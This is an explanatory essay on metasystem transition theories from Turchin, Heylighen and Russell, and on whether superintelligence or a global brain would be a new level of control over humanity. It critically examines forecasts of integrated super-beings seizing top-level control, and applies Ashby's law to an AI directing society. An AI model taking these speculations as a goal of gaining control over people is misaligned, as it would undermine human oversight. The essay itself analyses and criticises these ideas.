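# Superintelligence and the global brain as a new level of control: what metasystem theories claim and whether they predict anything about AI

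## Control, feedback and levels: the ideas behind the question

In metasystem theories, complexity evolves in levels. At each step, a new layer of control forms over systems that used to run on their own. For example, single cells became parts of organisms, and in some species organisms became parts of societies. Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, called such a step a metasystem transition in a 1977 book. A few years later Peter Russell, a British physicist, argued that humanity is becoming the brain of a living planet. Francis Heylighen, a systems scientist at the Free University of Brussels, combined the two ideas in a theory of the global brain, by which he means the intelligent network of people, computers and the links between them.

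The theories raise the question of whether an AI system, or a worldwide network of people and machines, would be another step in the series from cells to organisms to societies if it came to steer much of human activity.

Calling AI a new level of control would be of little use by itself, since it would only add AI to a list. It would be more useful if the earlier transitions to new levels followed rules that also hold for the next one, because we could then predict what AI will do to the people and institutions it steers. Whether the theories can support such predictions depends on a few ideas from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies.

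### The thermostat and its goal

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C in winter. The variable it controls is the air temperature, and the goal is 20°C. A sensor reads the temperature, and the thermostat switches on the heater if the reading is below the goal. If somebody opens a window and the air cools to 19.9°C, the heater comes on, and it goes off again when the air reaches 20°C. Each correction affects the next reading, and this closed loop is called feedback.

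*Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001) points out that a loop of this kind always acts late, because an error has to appear before the device can correct it. The delay rarely matters in a room, where the temperature changes slowly. A second sensor outside the house would let the heating start before the cold gets in, which engineers call feedforward, but it can also start the heating when the room doesn't need it, for example when someone has just lit the oven. Thick walls also help by reducing the effect of weather swings without any action, but they cannot by themselves keep a room above the average outdoor temperature.

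A system doesn't need a mind to have a goal in this sense, which is only a state that the system works to restore. Principia Cybernetica's *Goal-directedness*, a page from the online project run by Turchin, Heylighen and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, distinguishes this from stability. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom by itself after a push, whereas a warm room in January stays warm only while something burns fuel. The thermostat's goal comes from its designers. An organism's basic goal, survival, comes from natural selection, which eliminated the organisms that lacked it.

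Turchin's notion of control generalises the feedback loop. One system controls another when it limits the other's freedom on the basis of a representation of the other's state. In the thermostat, this representation is just the reading. According to Principia Cybernetica's *Control*, the controller may change the controlled system in any manner, up to destroying it, while the controlled system affects the controller only by altering that representation. Control need not involve orders or compulsion. Turchin's (1991) *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands* gives the example of a driver, who watches the road, turns the wheel and in this sense controls the car and its surroundings.

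The definition is deliberately broad, and those who proposed it admit that it includes systems most writers would not call control. When nearly every steady influence counts as control, finding it somewhere new is not much of a discovery. It can also be hard to tell which side is in control. Heylighen and Joslyn note that the diagram of a control loop looks the same upside down, with the environment in the controller's place. For them, the controller is the side whose actions affect the other more. That is obvious for a heater and a room, but when people and a network keep adjusting to each other, someone would have to measure which has more effect.

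### A controller for the controller

Heylighen and Joslyn imagine adding a second control loop to the thermostat. An infrared sensor detects whether anyone is in the room, and the new device sets the thermostat to a higher temperature, say 21°C, if someone is there and a lower one, say 16°C, if not. The device's goal is comfort without wasted fuel. It pursues this by changing the thermostat's goal, and the thermostat controls the heater. Human action is layered in the same way. The goal of staying alive sets the goal of getting enough water, which sets the goal of lifting a glass, which sets the goal of keeping the hand steady.

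In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) pointed out that if the lower regulator in this arrangement works perfectly, whoever sets its target has complete control over the outcome, whatever disturbances occur. Control at the higher level therefore depends on how well the lower regulator works.

Heylighen and Joslyn credit Aulin with the principle that a system needs more levels when its individual control loops are weaker. But each added level also brings noise and delay, so a designer does best to strengthen each loop and keep the levels few. Heylighen and Joslyn write that when disturbances become too varied for one regulator, a higher control level "must appear to allow further progress", and they place Turchin's metasystem transition at this point. The new level is required only for further progress, so the need for it does not determine whether a system will acquire it, stall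 or break down.

### Twelve disturbances, three responses

Ashby's principle of requisite variety is that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter. "Variety" is the number of different possible states or actions.

He set the principle out as a table, with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and the outcome of each pair in the cell where they meet. Suppose there are 12 disturbances and 3 responses, and no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so three responses can produce it for at most three. The 12 disturbances must therefore lead to at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. With six responses the minimum would be two, and the regulator would need at least 12 responses to hold the outcome constant. Depending on the table, the actual number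 of outcomes may be higher than the minimum.

On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In bits, the example comes to 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, and two bits are four outcomes.

The minimum of four depends on the condition about repeated outcomes. If each response gave the same outcome for two disturbances at a time, the minimum would fall to 12/(2 × 3) = 2. Thick walls have this effect, since they turn many kinds of weather into much the same indoor temperature. People often quote the law without the condition, as a rule that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects that version and cites a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, but still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

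Where the condition does hold, the law sets hard limits on central direction, because a regulator can do no more than its channels of communication can carry. Ashby illustrated this with an exercise about a general facing ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each report to the general at 60 letters a minute for 8 hours a day, with 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, against the enemy's 10 million. The general dictates orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours, which is 360,000 bits a day. Neither channel can carry enough for complete regulation. Ashby also put Hitler's power to regulate Germany at "just 1 man-power, and no more", and added that the future would have to test the statement. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI that tried to direct a society in detail, though the figures on the controller's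 side would be much larger.

The law is a theorem about which arrangements can occur in a rectangular table, and Ashby stressed that it does not depend on experiment. It can therefore show that a controller has too few different responses for its task, but it gives no reason to expect that a controller with more responses will appear.

### What "higher level" can mean

Arguments about AI and the global brain rely heavily on the term "higher level", which has three different meanings. A higher level may be a larger whole, as an organism is to its cells. It may be a controller of other systems, like the infrared sensor in the room. Or it may be a more capable system that can do what the others cannot.

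In an animal with a brain, all of these occur together, which is probably why people confuse them so easily. The animal is larger than its cells, its nervous system regulates many of them, and it can do things that no cell can. Other systems can have one of these properties without the others. The infrared sensor controls the thermostat, but it is smaller than the room and less intelligent than anyone in it. A good chess program plays better than any human but does not control anyone. A traffic jam is a larger whole than the cars in it, but it is no more intelligent than the least capable driver.

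The two candidates for the next step, the global brain and superintelligence, start from different senses of the phrase. Heylighen's global brain is a larger whole, and he credits it with its own intelligence, but he also writes in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011) that no individual, organisation or machine is in control of it. Calling it a new level of control therefore requires a further argument about how a network can control its members when none of its parts is in charge. A superintelligence is more capable by definition, but the definition doesn't specify what it controls.

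### Superintelligence

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave an early version of that definition. Good, a statistician, described a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was closer to right in expecting it to rely on vast artificial neural circuitry, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

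In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is good in only one domain. The definition does not require a single machine or a single mind, and Bostrom described three forms that a superintelligence could take.

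A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom gives the example of a brain emulation running at ten thousand times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can also do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. According to Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Bostrom requires its performance to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, so a network only as capable as today's firms, scientific communities and governments would not qualify.

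The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side are only a little quicker than one. Collectives need work that divides into parallel parts, and communication between the parts adds overhead. Bostrom nevertheless held that each form could eventually build the others, so they all have the same indirect reach.

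Of the three forms, collective superintelligence is the closest to the global brain, and Bostrom considered whether the internet might one day "wake up". He distinguished an internet that serves as the backbone of a loosely integrated collective from one that houses a single unified intellect, which he called at least conceivable. He also warned that a society with greater collective intelligence is not necessarily better off, or even wiser, so Russell and others who hope for a more harmonious planet need some other basis for that hope.

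### From Spencer to the Principia Cybernetica Project

Heylighen traces the comparison of society with a living body to Aristotle. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer made it systematic in *The Principles of Sociology* (1876–96), but he also saw that it fails for consciousness, which is concentrated in a small part of an animal's body but spread over all the members of a society. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit, wrote of a "noosphere", a layer of thought and communication around the Earth in which humanity would reach spiritual union. The Vatican suppressed these views, and Teilhard's major works were published only after his death in 1955. Vidal (2021) treats the global brain as almost a synonym for the noosphere. Cybernetics developed separately, from wartime work on artillery targeting and other control systems. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named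 the field in a 1948 book, and Ashby's introduction followed in 1956.

Turchin brought the two lines together. The title of his 1977 book, *The Phenomenon of Science*, echoes Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, but the book explains evolution through control. Russell's 1982 book, which popularized the phrase "global brain", drew more on Teilhard than on engineering. Turchin and Joslyn began working together in 1989, Heylighen joined them in 1990, and the three founded the Principia Cybernetica Project to develop an evolutionary philosophy over the internet. The project's *Metasystem Transition Theory* sets out to reconstruct all of history since the Big Bang as a sequence of metasystem transitions, and then to extrapolate the sequence for a first glimpse of the future. Heylighen has since conceded that the theory of evolution gives surprisingly little support to the assumption of steady progress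 towards higher levels, and that humanity is not yet a superorganism, a group of organisms so integrated that it functions as one.

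## Turchin's theory of metasystem transitions

Turchin developed the theory while working as a computer specialist in the Soviet Union. In the preface to *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), he recalls that he first used the idea of a metasystem transition to analyse the symbols and formal languages of science. It later seemed to him to fit the whole history of life, from the first cells to modern industry. In 1989, he and Joslyn condensed the theory into Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*. Turchin's *A Dialogue on Metasystem Transition* (1995) defends it in an imagined conversation with a doubter called S.

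### The definition

Take a system S of any kind, such as a living cell, and suppose that something makes copies of it, perhaps with small differences. The copies may then join into a larger system that also contains a mechanism controlling how they behave and multiply. This larger system is a metasystem, and its formation is a metasystem transition. Turchin wrote it as

S′ = C * (S1 + S2 + … + Sn)

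Here S1 to Sn are the systems that join, C is the controller, the star stands for control, and S′ is the metasystem.

Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition* describes each transition by its scope, which is the kind of system it integrates, and its scale, which is how many of those systems it integrates. When conscripts form an army, the scope is a single person and the scale is the number of conscripts. The scale can be as small as one, because a controller over a single system is still a new level of control. Turchin even counted molecules and crystals as metasystems.

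The formula assumes that the parts begin as copies of one another. Sharov (1998), in *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, adds another route, symbiosis, in which different kinds of previously separate systems join. A network of people and computers would have to take this route, since people and computers are not copies of each other. Sharov writes that success by either route depends on whether cooperation between the parts remains stable as they evolve.

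Often nobody knows the structure of the systems involved, so Turchin also described the transition by what the system does:

control of A = A′

A is the activity at the top level before the transition, and A′ is the new activity that controls it. In a mechanical calculator, the top activity is arithmetic. In a computer that stores its program in memory, the program controls which arithmetic operations the machine performs. Fortran, the first machine-independent programming language in Turchin's account, adds a third level, a translator that produces the machine's program from what the user has written. Principia Cybernetica adds in passing that a human user is always at the top of such a hierarchy. This is a reasonable assumption for calculators, but it would need an argument for an AI system that acts on its own for long periods.

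### How the controller works

The formula depends on C, the controller, and much of the *Dialogue* is about what a controller is. Turchin starts from agents, meaning anything that performs actions, from a person to a physical force. An agent is free if several actions are open to it, and one agent affects another by reducing the other's options. S objects that letting someone out of jail increases freedom. Turchin replies that it does so only by restricting the locks and the jailers.

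A controller contains an agent and a representation of the system it controls. When an animal acts on its surroundings, the representation is its perception of those surroundings, which narrows down what the animal does next.

A computer running a program has much more influence over its data than the data have over it. The machine can overwrite the data at any time. The data influence the machine only where the program contains a condition, such as "if x is less than y", and then only through the condition's yes-or-no result.

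Control of this kind doesn't need a goal. Turchin calls it regulation when the controller also represents a desired state and works towards it, as a thermostat does. He wanted the wider notion because some of his favourite examples are not regulation, such as the invention of formal logic, which turned mathematical proofs into objects that mathematicians could study. Two things can also control each other at the same time, like two men fighting, or DNA and the proteins that help to copy it.

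Turchin then broadens the notion of control to include a special case in which the controller has no representation. His example is cosmic rays, which "control" genes when they cause mutations. This creates a difficulty for his theory, because representation was what distinguished control from ordinary cause and effect, and without it anything that affects something else is a controller.

In a hierarchy of control units, representations travel upwards and goals travel downwards. In *Hierarchical Structures*, a chapter of the 1977 book, Turchin illustrates the upward path with a device that recognises drawings of houses. A million light-sensitive points deliver a million bits. The level above them registers only line segments, up to 400 at 40 bits each, or 16,000 bits in total. The next level registers only certain triangles, rectangles and parallelograms, in 5,830 bits, and the top level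 determines whether four of these shapes make a house. Each level works from a shorter summary than the one below and cannot respond to anything the summary leaves out, so the device reacts to a drawing of a round spot as it would to a blank sheet.

### From the moving cell to human culture

Turchin used the functional formula to trace a single sequence from the first moving cells to human society. At each step, a new activity begins to control one that was previously fixed or left to chance.

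| What comes under control | The new activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The position of a cell's parts | Movement | Cilia and flagella set the parts in motion |
| Movement | Irritability, or the simple reflex | A hydra pricked with a needle squeezes into a ball |
| Irritability | The complex reflex | An ant follows elaborate programs it was born with |
| Reflexes | Associating | A dog that always hears a whistle with its food comes to salivate at the whistle |
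| Associating | Thinking | Someone without a hammer drives in a nail with a bronze bust of Napoleon |
| Thinking | Culture | A society teaches its children a language, beliefs and rules |

In the hydra, a small water animal, the nerve cells that sense touch connect directly to the nerve cells that control the muscles. In a complex reflex, a network of other nerve cells links the two, so the response depends on the animal's internal state, including its current goal, as well as on the touch. These connections stay the same for the animal's whole life, whereas an animal that can form associations changes some of its connections through experience.

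In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin defined thinking as the ability to link known steps in imagination, which he argued dogs lack. A dog may know how to drag a bench and how to jump a fence from a bench already beside it, but it will not drag the bench to the fence in order to jump over unless someone has taught it the whole sequence. Turchin also gave an abstract example. From situation A, an animal can reach B, C or D. From B it can reach E or F, from D it can reach G, H, I or J, and from I it can reach B, C or the goal, Z. An animal that knows each step but cannot link them will never set out for Z. A person tries the links in imagination, rejects dead ends such as A–B–E, and finds A–D–I–Z. This is much faster than trying the steps physically, and a mistake that would be fatal in practice does no harm. Turchin conceded that apes show the beginnings of this ability, since they stack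 cubes to reach food, and he called his whole account of thinking a hypothesis.

Culture extends the process beyond the single brain. In an example from the *Dialogue*, someone in hiding watches enemies go into a cave. The watcher's brain can keep track unaided if three go in and two come out, but if twenty go in and nineteen come out, the watcher needs an aid such as a pile of pebbles. Numbers, words and scientific theories are more elaborate tools of the same kind, and all members of a society use and improve the same ones. Turchin concluded that a society is a single "super-being", whose body consists of all its people and everything they have made.

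Heylighen disagreed about this rung. The *Dialogue* reports that he thought social integration only adds constraints on how people exchange thoughts, and does not control the development of new systems of thinking. In that case society would be a larger whole without a new level of control. Turchin replied that society does exercise such control, because it turns individuals' thoughts into systems of thinking and implants these in the next generation. He argued that an isolated person could not produce our culture even in a million years. The reply shows that culture shapes thought, but it is not obvious where in teaching and tradition the controller's representation of its members would be.

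The ladder is also less regular than its six formulas suggest. In *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, Turchin says that the joining of cells into multicellular organisms is a transition in structure only and has no functional formula, so the standard example of a metasystem transition has no rung. The *Dialogue* says that nerve nets probably evolved through a series of transitions, but treats them as one. Somebody else could divide the same history into four rungs or ten, so knowing a rung's number is little help in predicting the next one.

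### Why evolution would build in levels

Turchin had two reasons to expect larger systems to last longer. First, the forces holding a structure together grow with its volume, whereas disturbances from outside grow with its surface. Doubling the edges of a cube multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four. Second, when more systems join, there are more variations to try, which raises the chance that one of them is useful.

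Trial and error becomes impractical as a system grows, because the number of possible arrangements rises much faster than the number of units. Five units in a row have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, few enough to try them all. A hundred units have about 9.3 × 10^157. A search that tested a billion billion orders every second for ten billion years would get through roughly 3 × 10^35 of them, a negligible fraction.

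Nervous systems are even harder to explain by blind search. In *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, Turchin compares two ways of connecting sense cells to the cells that trigger action, where each cell is either on or off. If each sense cell connects to just one action cell, and the connection either copies or reverses the signal, two pairs allow 2 × 2 = 4 patterns of behaviour. If each action cell may depend in any way on both sense cells, there are 256. With a hundred sense cells and a hundred action cells connected in this second way, Turchin puts the number at about 10 to the power 10^32. Blind search could not find a good network among so many, yet animals with millions of such cells exist.

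Turchin argues that evolution searches in stages. Trial and error finds a useful combination of a few units, reproduction multiplies it, and the whole combination then serves as one unit in the next round of trials. Even two light-sensitive cells are useful if they sit on opposite sides of the body, because the difference between their signals can guide an animal towards the light or away from it.

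Grouping reduces the search for the hundred units to at most 2,904 trials. The units are first divided into 20 groups of 5. Each group has 120 possible orders, so finding the right order in all of them takes at most 20 × 120 = 2,400 trials. Each ordered group then counts as one unit, and the 20 new units form 4 groups of 5, which take at most 4 × 120 = 480 trials. That leaves 4 units, which have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders and so take at most 24 trials.

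This example assumes that we already know which units belong together. If the members of the first group also have to be found by trial and error, there are 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 possibilities, or about nine billion. That is far more than 120, but still far fewer than 10^157.

A more serious assumption is that each partial success is stable and recognisable by itself. The right group of five has to survive and be of some use before the other 95 units are in place. If it is useful only as part of the finished hundred, nothing distinguishes it from the 119 wrong orders, and the search has to start again from the full number. Turchin acknowledged that a hierarchy can evolve only if each new level, and its later expansion, helps the animal to survive. But his evidence that this condition holds is mainly that complex animals exist, which the argument was supposed to explain.

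The American economist Herbert Simon had made a similar case in 1962, in *The Architecture of Complexity*. Simon imagined two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts and often stop to answer the telephone. One ​builds each watch as a single assembly, which falls apart whenever he puts it down unfinished. The other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins these in tens, and loses only a little work at each interruption. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, the first watchmaker finishes only about 44 of every million watches he starts.

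Simon's watchmakers already know how to build a watch, so their story is about the stability of the intermediate stages, not the search for them. His example of a safe is closer to Turchin's argument. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar who can only test complete combinations needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Turchin's staged search needs both subassemblies that hold together and some signal, like the click, that each part is correct before the whole is complete.

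Even if both are present, the argument explains only why complex things consist of parts within parts, not why a controller should appear over those parts. Simon's watch has several levels of assembly, but no level had to control the others while the watchmaker built it.

S complains in the *Dialogue* that there is "something mystical" about how the new controller emerges. Turchin answers that there is no general mechanism, since it depends on the physical nature of the system, and gives examples. Sometimes a stable whole can form only after enough parts have come together, as with a crystal. In groups of animals and people, a small advantage may grow by itself. A slightly stronger animal gets more food and becomes stronger still, and the first person to own a gun can prevent the others from getting one. These are plausible ways for a controller to arise, but the gun example doesn't depend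 on the combinatorial argument, and nothing guarantees that the group will be better off.

### Branching growth of the penultimate level

Turchin held that a rudimentary controller usually forms while there are still only a few similar systems below it, because trial and error can only deal with a few. Once the controller works, more copies of those systems become useful, and they multiply. He called this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level, which is the level just below the new controller.

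An animal with a few light-sensitive cells gains little from having more of them until something can combine their signals and turn them into action. Once such a mechanism exists, the number of light-sensitive cells grows rapidly. Turchin explained the large human cerebral cortex in the same way. He believed that the brain stores its associations there, and that the cortex grew because control over associating had appeared. His other examples include the growth of multicellular bodies and of populations in well-organised societies.

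Turchin's most detailed example comes from mathematics. The Egyptians had a formula for the area of a circle that amounts to taking π as 3.16, but neither they nor the Babylonians had anything resembling a proof. The Greeks introduced proof, which controls the production of formulas by requiring each formula to follow from statements that nobody doubts. According to Turchin, the mathematics of the ancient East had hardly changed for up to two thousand years, and then in one or two centuries the Greeks created all the geometry that schoolchildren learn today. With algebra, mathematicians later began to work on the formulas themselves, and the number of formulas grew again.

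Under the law, the controller comes first and the multiplication follows, an order that historians and biologists could in principle check. But almost anything can count as a rudimentary controller. Principia Cybernetica says that control in the first multicellular organisms consisted merely of holding the cells together, with no separate part that did the controlling. On that reading, any group of cells that stays together already has a controller, so any growth that follows will agree with the law. Turchin also said only that multiplication "typically" follows, and he gave no rate or upper limit.

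### The stairway and the place of science

Some transitions open the way to an endless series of others. In *From Step to Step*, Turchin compares this to a small child at the foot of a giant stairway. For years the child cannot climb even one step, but once it has grown enough to climb the first, it can climb them all.

Toolmaking has this property because a tool is itself an object that people can work on. Someone who can make a tool for working on wood or stone can make another tool to improve the first, and a third to improve the second. The series can continue only if each step produces the same kind of thing it started from. Turchin saw modern industry as the result of such a series. In his account, further transitions came when people domesticated plants and animals, produced their own materials by smelting metal, replaced muscle power with engines, and finally began to automate the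 control of the engines.

Mathematics has the same property, since later mathematicians studied what earlier ones had been doing. Euclid proved theorems. David Hilbert made proofs the subject of a mathematical theory, and Kurt Gödel then proved that formal systems of this kind contain statements that can be neither proved nor refuted within them.

Turchin placed science at the top of the hierarchy mainly because each new level of science can treat the level below as an object and build on it. This is possible because scientific language tends to become formal, so a machine can use it and it no longer depends on what any particular person has in mind. Turchin thought that art lacks this capacity, because a work of art means nothing unless it affects someone, and the human body and mind stay much the same. He argued that new science matters more and more as it accumulates while the role of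 new art stays constant, a view he expected to offend many people.

Turchin also regarded science as the brain of the social super-being. When he wrote *The Phenomenon of Science*, the growth rates of population, production and science were in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 4. In the last chapter, he compared this to an animal whose muscles grow faster than its body and whose brain grows faster than its muscles.

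When Turchin called science the highest level, he meant that it was the latest in the sequence of transitions, not that nothing could overrule it. He admitted that emotion often overrules reason. But his hierarchy has a gap here, because the top level of control is supposed to hold the supreme goal, from which all the lower goals follow. Turchin wrote that science cannot supply this goal, just as studying a railway timetable will not help someone who does not know where to go. The goal has to come from an act of free choice. In control terms, science is then an unusually good representation of the world, and the controller is whoever chooses what to do with it.

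### Human super-beings

Turchin believed that people would choose immortality, and this belief underlies his best-known forecast. The *Manifesto* predicts that humanity will continue to integrate in width, forming a world society with a world government and bringing the biosphere under human control. It also predicts continued integration in depth, with people connecting their nervous systems directly and becoming parts of "human super-beings". Turchin and Joslyn called their ideas about this "very abstract and vague", but argued for them.

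Turchin considered the sense organs a very poor channel of communication between brains. He argued that groups of people who could exchange information directly would have such an intellectual advantage that selection would favour them, and they would take over the top level of control in the world. The combined network would also need a controller, and Turchin hoped that this new level of control would bring a higher form of consciousness.

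People would join for what Turchin called cybernetic immortality. In this view, a person is a form of organisation that could survive a change in the material that carries it. People would be born and grow up much as they do now. When ageing became a problem, they would connect to the larger system, and their minds would continue there after their bodies failed. Principia Cybernetica's 1993 page *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)* describes hybrids of living tissue and electronics that would survive the death of one component. It leaves open whether the result would be one being or a society of them. Turchin expected such combinations of people and machines, not machines alone, to lead further evolution.

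Turchin had changed his view of the individual by then. In 1977 he expected that a merged consciousness might be immortal, but he saw no possibility of bringing back individual people and added that they were "not worth resurrection". The *Manifesto* calls the death of a human brain "an evolutionary absurdity", because the brain is now the source of new ideas and evolution gains nothing by destroying it. Turchin cites no new evidence for the change. S objects that the argument treats evolution as if it had intentions. Turchin accepts the objection and says the argument should be read as a metaphor, but still finds it convincing.

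Turchin and Joslyn expected that only part of humanity, probably a small part, would integrate, and that the rest would live on as "human plankton". They inferred this from the shape of life on Earth, which they compared to a pyramid whose base widens as its top rises. Humans control the biosphere, but plankton and other simple organisms still make up most of its mass. Integration would also have to be voluntary, and people differ in how much they want immortality.

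The *Manifesto* says that the integrated part would nevertheless control the universe in the end. It argues that people will choose to travel to a distant star only if they benefit from the journey. Mortal humans would need ten, twenty or fifty generations to arrive, so no one who chose to leave would live to see the destination. Turchin and Joslyn concluded that only integrated, immortal beings can conquer outer space.

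The forecast also relies on the stronger claim that humanity will die out if it sets itself goals incompatible with integration, because "all that does not develop perishes". Turchin's own examples contradict this. He described ant society as both an evolutionary blind alley and absolutely stable. Plankton did not integrate either, yet he cites its abundance as evidence for the pyramid. On the evidence he cites, a species that stops at its present level of organisation may lose its influence over what happens next, but it need not disappear. Elsewhere he wrote more carefully that further constructive evolution is possible but not necessary.

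### The charge of totalitarianism

Turchin's theory was bound to alarm people, because it equates evolution with increasing control and has a minority end up controlling the universe. In the 1977 book, he warned that comparing society to an organism carries a great danger, because a vulgarised form of the comparison can lead to the idea of a "fascist-type totalitarian state". He added that a theory is not false just because it can be vulgarised.

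Critics made the accusation anyway, especially against *The Inertia of Fear*, a later book in which Turchin condemned the Soviet system and outlined his evolutionary ideas about society. A reviewer in an American military journal, Major James F. Kealey, accused him of justifying a new order "as totalitarian as the one he left in disgust". In the *Dialogue*, S says that the *Manifesto* brings back Stalinism, with the masses carrying out plans that a higher level made for them.

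This badly misdescribed Turchin's intentions. In 1968 he signed letters protesting against the persecution of Soviet dissidents. In 1973 he publicly defended the physicist Andrei Sakharov, for which his institute demoted him and, in 1974, dismissed him. He then chaired the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International, as the historian Loren Graham relates in the foreword to *The Phenomenon of Science*. The KGB seized half the manuscript of *The Inertia of Fear*, and he had to write that half again.

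Turchin first answers the charge by explaining what he means by "control" and "hierarchy". Control in his sense need not involve force, and it may even help the person concerned. A guide who leads someone out of a maze by the hand is exercising control, and so is a mother who kisses her child. A hierarchy is only an ordering, and people belong to many at once. A colonel, for example, commands his regiment but obeys his wife. Turchin argued that a democracy has at least as many hierarchies as a totalitarian state, but that they work differently. In a democracy, markets, regulations and bank lending guide an industry, while a totalitarian state uses direct orders.

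This definition answers critics who only disliked the word "control". But it covers both a kiss and a secret police, so we can't use it to predict which of the two a future controller will resemble.

Turchin also argued that when culture drives evolution, new ideas come from free individuals. A totalitarian state achieves unity by suppressing these individuals and so destroys the source of its own development. He called it a "pseudosolution" to the problem of integration and expected it to decay. He thought pure individualism was no better, since it leaves life without a higher purpose and provokes totalitarianism as a reaction. The task was to combine integration with freedom, which he believed evolution had already done once. Cells in a body still feed and divide, and the body depends on this to live. He thought free creativity was as basic to a human being as these functions are to a cell,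 so a super-being would have to preserve it.

The comparison with cells is the weakest part of the reply. Turchin himself noted that systems which join a metasystem become specialised and lose their capacity for other activities, including those they would need to live independently. A muscle cell in an animal is well fed, but it has few of the options of a free-living cell. If people joined a super-being on the same terms, they might keep only the abilities it needed from them, and it is disputed whether freedom would be one of those.

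S also asks about people who do not integrate, and foresees a race of masters and a race of slaves. Turchin answers that the division follows from respect for freedom, since the only alternative would be to force everyone to integrate. People who refuse must "be prepared to accept the consequences". By Turchin's own forecast, whatever the integrated part of humanity decided to do could still affect them.

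Turchin worried about a controller that nobody could ever replace. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, he wrote that avoiding the perfectly stable and contented societies in the novels of Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley would require a guarantee that no control structure is ever final. He did not know whether such a guarantee is possible. He advised preserving as many variations as possible, even in miniature, and never closing off a path irreversibly.

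## Russell's global brain: humanity as the mind of a living planet

Turchin hoped that a new level of control would bring a higher form of consciousness. For Peter Russell, higher consciousness was the next step in evolution, and a controller played little part in his account. Russell studied theoretical physics at Cambridge, then spent a winter in the Himalayan foothills with Maharishi Mahesh Yogi, the founder of Transcendental Meditation. In *Preface to 1st Edition of The Global Brain*, he recalls coming home convinced that higher states of consciousness would transform the world if everyone could reach them. He taught meditation for several years and published his book in 1982, as *The Awakening Earth* in Britain and *The Global Brain* in the United States.

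The book argues from similarities, chiefly between the Earth and an organism and between society and a brain. Russell considered most of these to be homologies rather than mere analogies, like the matching bones in the forelimbs of a dog, a seal and a bat. He thought they gave a strong reason to expect society to develop as earlier systems had. But a bat's wing resembles a seal's flipper because both animals inherited the limb from a common ancestor. A society and a brain have no such ancestor, so we would need another reason, such as a shared mechanism, to expect one to develop like the other.

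Russell wrote in the same preface that he did not mean his material as a prediction or a scientific proof. But 25 years later, in *Preface from 3rd Edition of The Global Brain* (2007), he described the global brain as something he had predicted and that "has today become a reality".

### The living Earth

Russell started from a 1975 article by James Lovelock, a British chemist who had advised a team in California on how to look for life on Mars. Lovelock reasoned that living things take in, transform and expel matter, so they should keep a planet's atmosphere from becoming the mixture that chemistry alone would produce. *The Gaia Hypothesis*, a chapter of Russell's book, compares this to a jar of sugar water. If yeast grows in the jar, the water ends up with less sugar than it would have without life, and a good deal of alcohol. The Martian atmosphere was close to chemical equilibrium, so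 Lovelock concluded that Mars was very probably lifeless. Earth's air is 21% oxygen, which reacts so readily that without life there would be almost none.

Lovelock then proposed that living things, together with the air, oceans and soil, form a system that keeps the planet fit for life. He named it Gaia, after the Greek Earth goddess. Russell's evidence includes the Earth's surface temperature, which has stayed within a narrow range for hundreds of millions of years although the sun has grown hotter. It also includes the sea's salt content, which has stayed at about 3.4% even though rivers keep adding salt. Some critics attributed this stability to luck. Russell replied that a cell in a human body might equally believe that the body sweats in the heat by luck.

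This reply assumes what it should prove. Physiologists can trace how the body detects heat and responds to it, which is why we don't call sweating luck, and Gaia would need mechanisms of the same kind. Lovelock later described one on an imaginary planet, Daisyworld, where only dark and light daisies grow. Dark daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, so they do best under a weak sun and heat the planet as they spread. As the sun brightens, the light daisies do better, and they cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. This keeps the temperature fairly steady over a wide range of sunlight. In *Does Gaia want rid of humans?*, a personal essay on Russell's idea, Williams (2021) notes that Lovelock used Daisyworld to show that planetary regulation needs no awareness. It needs no separate controller either, so even a self-regulating Earth would not be evidence for a planetary mind or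 a new level of control.

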